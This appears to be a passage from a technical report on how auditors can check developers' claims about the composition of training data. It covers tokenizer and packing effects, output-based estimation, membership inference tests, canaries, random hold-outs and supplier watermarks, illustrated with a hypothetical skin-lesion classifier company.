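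In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 language models using 54 tokenizers. They note that a language's shares of the tokenizer's text and the model's training text "need not coincide". In a further experiment, they gave Tamil the largest share of any language in the tokenizer's text, though it made up only about 0.1% of the model's training text. The model predicted Tamil text worse than one whose tokenizer's text had far less Tamil, so someone judging by the tokenizer would have overestimated the model's coverage of Tamil.

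The same study found a gap between the files and the text used in training, which would affect even an auditor with access to all the files. The training program drew documents in fixed proportions, packed them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and cut off whatever did not fit. This discarded between 30% and 44% of the text.

Some languages lost more text in packing than others. With one tokenizer, Chinese's share of the training text was 38% larger than its share of the text the program had drawn. With a tokenizer built only on English, Tamil's share was 41% smaller, probably because such a tokenizer splits Tamil into many more tokens, so fewer Tamil documents fit. Changes of that size would turn a 5% share of the drawn text into 6.9% or 3.0% of the training text. A developer making a coverage claim should therefore specify whether it measured the share before or after packing.

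### Tests on larger models

In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only generated text to estimate the broad makeup of the pretraining data (the bulk text used in the first stage of training) for models with up to 65 billion parameters. They gave each model neutral prompts, used a classifier to sort the output into categories such as code and academic papers, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. The correction works like the Rogan-Gladen formula but handles many categories at once.

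The team tested eight open models whose developers had published the makeup of their training data. They measured the overlap between the estimated and published makeup, which is 100% for a perfect estimate and 95% if 5% of the data would have to move to another category to make the two match.

| Categories | Models tested | Overlap with the published makeup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad types of text | 4 | 79% to 95% |
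| 17 narrower types | 3 | 62% to 66% |
| 87 programming languages | 1 | 30% |

The model with 65 billion parameters scored 94% on the six broad types, while the obvious alternative, adding up tests on individual records, scored at most 48%. With narrower categories, the advantage was much smaller, sometimes only about three percentage points.

Even 95% overlap could not confirm that 5% of a dataset is in Swahili, since the misplaced 5% could be the Swahili. The method also assumes that the auditor knows every category in the data and that the model's output in each category resembles its training text. Luo and colleagues note that prompts and later training can distort the output, so a commercial chatbot may be harder to test than these open models.

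*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Data Proportion Detection, which estimates the makeup of a model's training data by combining the proportions in the model's output with a formula that relates training shares to the model's loss.

Methods that read the weights have so far worked only on much smaller models. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the makeup of fine-tuning data from the weights before and after fine-tuning. It blended the two sets of weights to imitate the missing checkpoints between them, then measured which kinds of example would have pushed the model in the direction it moved. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for the smallest GPT-2, both language models from before 2020. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points.

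If the skin-lesion company had started from a public image classifier, an auditor could try *WARP* on its model. But nobody has shown that the method works on images, and an error of 4.6 points would make it hard to tell 12% from 20%.

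## Can membership inference confirm that claimed data were used?

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a particular record was in its training data. The test is rarely conclusive for a single record that the model processed only once. Results pooled over many records can provide strong evidence that the developer used at least part of a declared batch, as long as someone chose at random, before training, which records to leave out. Membership inference cannot establish a group's share of the training data.

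### How the test works

A model usually has a lower loss on records from its training data than on similar new ones, so the simplest test flags any record whose loss is below a threshold as training data. But loss also depends on how easy the record is. A sharp photograph of an ordinary mole may have a low loss even if the invented skin-lesion company never used it, while a blurred photograph of a rare cancer may have a high loss even if the model trained on it many times.

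A stronger version allows for this by training reference models, some with the record and some without. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the best-known method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The auditor fits a bell curve to the results from each set of models, then divides the height of one curve by the height of the other:

Λ = N(x; μ₁, σ₁) / N(x; μ₀, σ₀).

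Here x is the loss of the developer's model on the record, N is the height of the bell curve at x, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the losses for models trained with the record (1) or without it (0). Suppose the average loss is 0.40 with the image and 0.55 without it, both standard deviations are 0.05, and the company's model has a loss of 0.42. Then Λ is about 27, which means the observed loss is about 27 times as likely if the company used the image as if it did not.

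Training reference models requires similar data and a lot of computation. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the most realistic case as one where the auditor has a single deployed model and cannot train others.

### How accurate it is on language models

Researchers usually report the performance of a membership inference test as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of training records that the test correctly flags against the share of other records that it wrongly flags, as the score threshold changes. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

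A membership inference test with a respectable AUC can still be useless, because an accusation requires a low false positive rate. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), a simple test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.61 on an image classifier, but it did hardly better than chance when the researchers allowed very few false positives.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined how well the strongest tests could perform. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. With 128 reference models for each test and one pass through a typical amount of data, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models barely helped, but additional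 passes raised one model's AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result for a single record.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) used a closer comparison than any real auditor could get. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the data and training order for its OLMo 2 language models. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of AI2's training of the 1-billion-parameter model, changing only 0.2% of the chunks of text. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The model from AI2's own run served as the reference.

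The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document's likelihood rose more than its partner's. But the AUC was only 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. Separate thresholds for each type of text raised the detection rate to 16.5%, largely because short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easy to detect. Without a reference model, the best test had an AUC of 0.566.

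Outsiders often cannot obtain a model's loss, but the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) needs only the text the model generates. The researchers gave a model the first half of a document, generated 50 continuations (100 for books), and measured how many word sequences matched the real second half. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.83 when they compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, but only 0.55 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. Much of the apparent success in the first comparison therefore probably came from differences in topic and date.

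### Look-alike images

Membership tests can work better on image classifiers, because repeated passes through the data leave a stronger trace. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) measured attack AUCs of up to 0.94 on small classifiers that had memorised their training images but did poorly on new ones.

Rezaei and Liu's tests also flagged unused images that resembled the training images. For one classifier, they searched a public dataset for the images closest to those the tests had identified as training data. Three tests that account for each image's difficulty wrongly flagged these look-alikes between 32 and 1,842 times as often as other unused images. They conclude that such tests are better at identifying kinds of images than individual images.

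This is a problem if the skin-lesion company adds 40,000 borrowed pictures of dark skin to its declared dataset but trains only on its original images. The model has learned from 60,000 genuine images of dark skin, so a test might flag borrowed pictures that look like them as training data.

### Why an outsider cannot prove that a developer used a given record

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests would not solve the underlying problem, which is that outsiders cannot measure a test's false positive rate. To convince a judge, a copyright owner needs to know this rate, meaning how often the test would flag the work if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it requires training many such models, but outsiders do not know the rest of the data or the exact procedure,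 and they could not afford the training anyway.

Estimating the false positive rate from other unused records does not solve this. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article would still have a low loss on it, while none would have a low loss on other unused articles. The false positive rate for that article is 50%, but the estimate from the other articles would be zero.

A common source of unused records is text published after the developer stopped collecting data. Such text covers newer events, so it may be less predictable to a model than older text, whether or not the model trained on the older text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Pythia models and Wikipedia. A leading test separated older articles from those written after 2023 with an AUC of about 0.7, but could not separate used from unused articles of the same period.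 When the team replaced the older articles with passages that the developers had kept out of training, the AUC was again 0.7, although the model had trained on neither set.

Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference in topics. Zhang and colleagues object that this tests only a few weeks of articles, that official cutoff dates can be wrong, and that the developer may have copied the website long before the cutoff.

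Maini and colleagues instead suggest comparing a published work with its author's unpublished drafts. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and other people write about published works. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". Even a model trained without her books would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data would still include the name in reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of those as well.

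### A bound that holds for any model

The difficulty disappears if the owner adds something random and meaningless to the data before releasing them. Researchers call such an addition a canary. Suppose a newspaper picks one code at random from N possible codes and hides it in an article. After the model's release, it ranks all N codes by the model's loss and concludes that the developer used the article if its own code is among the k lowest. Zhang and colleagues prove that

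false positive rate ≤ k / N.

The proof is short:

1. Take any model whose training did not depend on which code the newspaper picked.
2. For that model, at most k of the N codes can be among the k lowest (fewer if some are tied).
3. The newspaper was equally likely to pick any of the N codes, so the chance that it picked one of those is at most k / N.
4. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models the developer might have trained.

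With 1,000 codes and k = 10, the newspaper would wrongly accuse the developer at most 1% of the time. It doesn't need to know anything about the developer's other data or training method. The code has to be meaningless so that other people are unlikely to repeat it, because the proof fails if it appears on other pages that the developer does use.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long passages that a model reproduces word for word, since it is very unlikely to do so by chance.

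### What changes in a coverage audit

In a copyright case, a false positive implicates an innocent developer. A coverage auditor instead suspects that the developer did not use data it claims to have used, so a false positive lets a false claim pass, and a missed training record casts suspicion on an honest developer. The auditor therefore needs a test that rarely misses training records, and current tests on single records miss too many. The OLMo test has a 3.8% detection rate, so its failure to flag a document lowers the odds that the developer used it by only about 3%.

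A developer defending a coverage claim benefits if the model contains a clear trace of the claimed data, whereas one accused of copying would prefer no trace. The developer making the claim therefore has a reason to help set up a randomised test before training. If it is dishonest, it also has a reason to fake the trace, which copyright researchers do not usually have to consider.

### Pooling weak signals

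*Excess Separability* (2026) describes individual membership as nearly undetectable in large language models, but calls detecting a whole dataset a much easier statistical problem. In the OLMo study, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, too little to judge one document. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n, so with 13 pairs the expected difference is 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6, standard errors.

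The table shows how many pairs an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer used the documents, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI2's checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| AI2's run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| AI2's run with the same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

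Maini and colleagues call a pooled test of this kind dataset inference. They use half of the records to learn which of 52 simple membership tests are informative for that type of text, then apply the combined tests to the other half. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the method distinguished text used in training from unused text in all 20 parts of the training collection, with no false positives. They needed at most 1,000 records for each part, and about 100 for more than half of the parts.

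The two sets of records must come from the same source, and pooling makes a mismatch worse. In the OLMo study, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the team never inserted, because it had trained on other papers. This increase was 1.8 times as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When the team compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Even well-matched data do not guarantee a correct result. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports a method that made no mistakes when the datasets differed, but when they came from the same distribution, it wrongly identified 2 of 20 models in one test and 3 of 20 in another.

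### Random hold-outs

A cooperating developer can leave out of training a set of records that the auditor picks at random, which provides a comparison group that differs from the training data only by chance. The skin-lesion company could commit to its 500,000 images, and a public random number would then select 5,000 of them to withhold. About 1,000 of those would come from the 100,000 images that it declares as dark skin.

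After training, the auditor pairs each withheld dark-skin image with a randomly chosen one that the company says it used, and counts the pairs in which the declared image has the lower loss. If the company used none of its declared dark-skin images, each pair is like a coin toss. The auditor would expect to count 500 pairs out of 1,000, and would count 527 or more only about 5% of the time. If the company used all its declared dark-skin images and the test has an AUC of 0.60, the auditor would expect to count 600.

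This works without reference models and without any knowledge of how the company trained its model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used the same kind of randomisation to check whether training protects privacy. They flip a coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it, train one model, and then guess the results of the coin flips. Under differential privacy of strength ε, each guess can be right with a probability of at most

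e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

If the model does not depend on the records at all, ε is zero and the limit is 50%. When ε is 0.1, the limit is 52.5%, so a developer that protects its patients this strongly leaves an auditor little evidence that it used their images.

The auditor should take some precautions:

- Withhold all images of a chosen patient. If the company trained on 19 photographs of a patient, the model may also have a low loss on the twentieth. The auditor should then test one image per patient, which leaves fewer pairs.
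- Choose the images to compare with the withheld ones only after training, so that the company cannot train on just those.
- Ask the hospitals to keep the withheld images. A company that had them could deliberately train its model to do badly on them, which would make the other images look used.
- Run the test on the committed weights, since the company could rig an online service to report false losses.

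Even with these precautions, the company might pass after using only some of its declared images. If it trained on 60,000 of the 100,000 and left out the 40,000 borrowed pictures, the expected count would be 560, and the actual count would reach 527 about 98% of the time. An auditor who found 560 could not tell whether the company had skipped 40% of the images or the test was weaker than expected. Training a comparable model on all the declared images would show what count to expect, but membership inference is meant to avoid that extra training. Memorization tests on checkpoints are easier because they can be run before the trace of the data fades. In the OLMo study, documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

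The auditor can do better by testing each supplier's images separately. If all the borrowed images came from one declared source, about 400 of them would be among the withheld images. The auditor would expect the retained image to have the lower loss in about 200 of those 400 pairs, compared with 240 if the company had used the borrowed images. The company could hide this by spreading the borrowed images among its real suppliers, but then the suppliers' records would contradict the company's claim.

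### Identifiers from data suppliers

Suppliers can also randomise their data before the developer receives them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add the same random string of characters to many documents, then compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. To see whether this could work on a large model, they tested BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on random-looking strings (hashes) that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect the hashes that appeared at least 90 times.

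Repetition matters because a single ordinary record leaves little trace. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports on a training run that included random marks and left out 1,000 others for comparison. In the same run, membership tests found no meaningful signal for ordinary records that appeared only a few times.

To test a claim about Swahili, each of 50 publishers could put its own string in a few hundred articles. If a publisher's string ranked first among 1,000 possible strings, the auditor could conclude that the developer had used text from that publisher, with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. A string that ranked in the middle would be weaker evidence that the developer had not used the publisher's text, because a filter might have removed the string.

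The publishers have to keep their strings secret, because a developer that knew them could train on the strings alone and leave out the articles. Wei and colleagues also tested a less visible mark, which replaces some letters with characters that look identical to readers but are encoded differently on a computer. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) warns that both kinds of mark can interfere with search engines.

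For image classifiers, Wei and colleagues point to a 2020 method that adds random changes to the pixels. Hospitals that supplied skin photographs would have to make sure these changes did not affect the diagnosis.

### Why confirmed records do not give a share

If an auditor tests every declared image, the share of dark skin among the flagged images can be misleading, because tests detect some groups more easily than others. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that minority groups were more exposed to membership inference in all the datasets it covers. Suppose a test flags 8% of the company's dark-skin training images and 4% of its light-skin ones. It would flag 4,800 of the 60,000 dark-skin images and 17,600 of the 440,000 light-skin images. Dark skin would make up 21% of the flagged images, which would seem to confirm the false 20% claim.

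To correct for this, the auditor would need to know each group's detection rate in this model, and those rates can differ widely. In the OLMo study, with a 1% false positive rate for each type of text, the test detected 52% of StackExchange posts but 5.5% of full scientific papers. Detection also rises with repetition. For scientific papers, it rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. A developer that repeated its scarce dark-skin images would therefore make them easier to detect without adding any new ones.

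Like the memorization test, membership inference can also miss undeclared data, because it tests only the records that someone thinks to check. The auditor could confirm every declared image without discovering that the company had used others.
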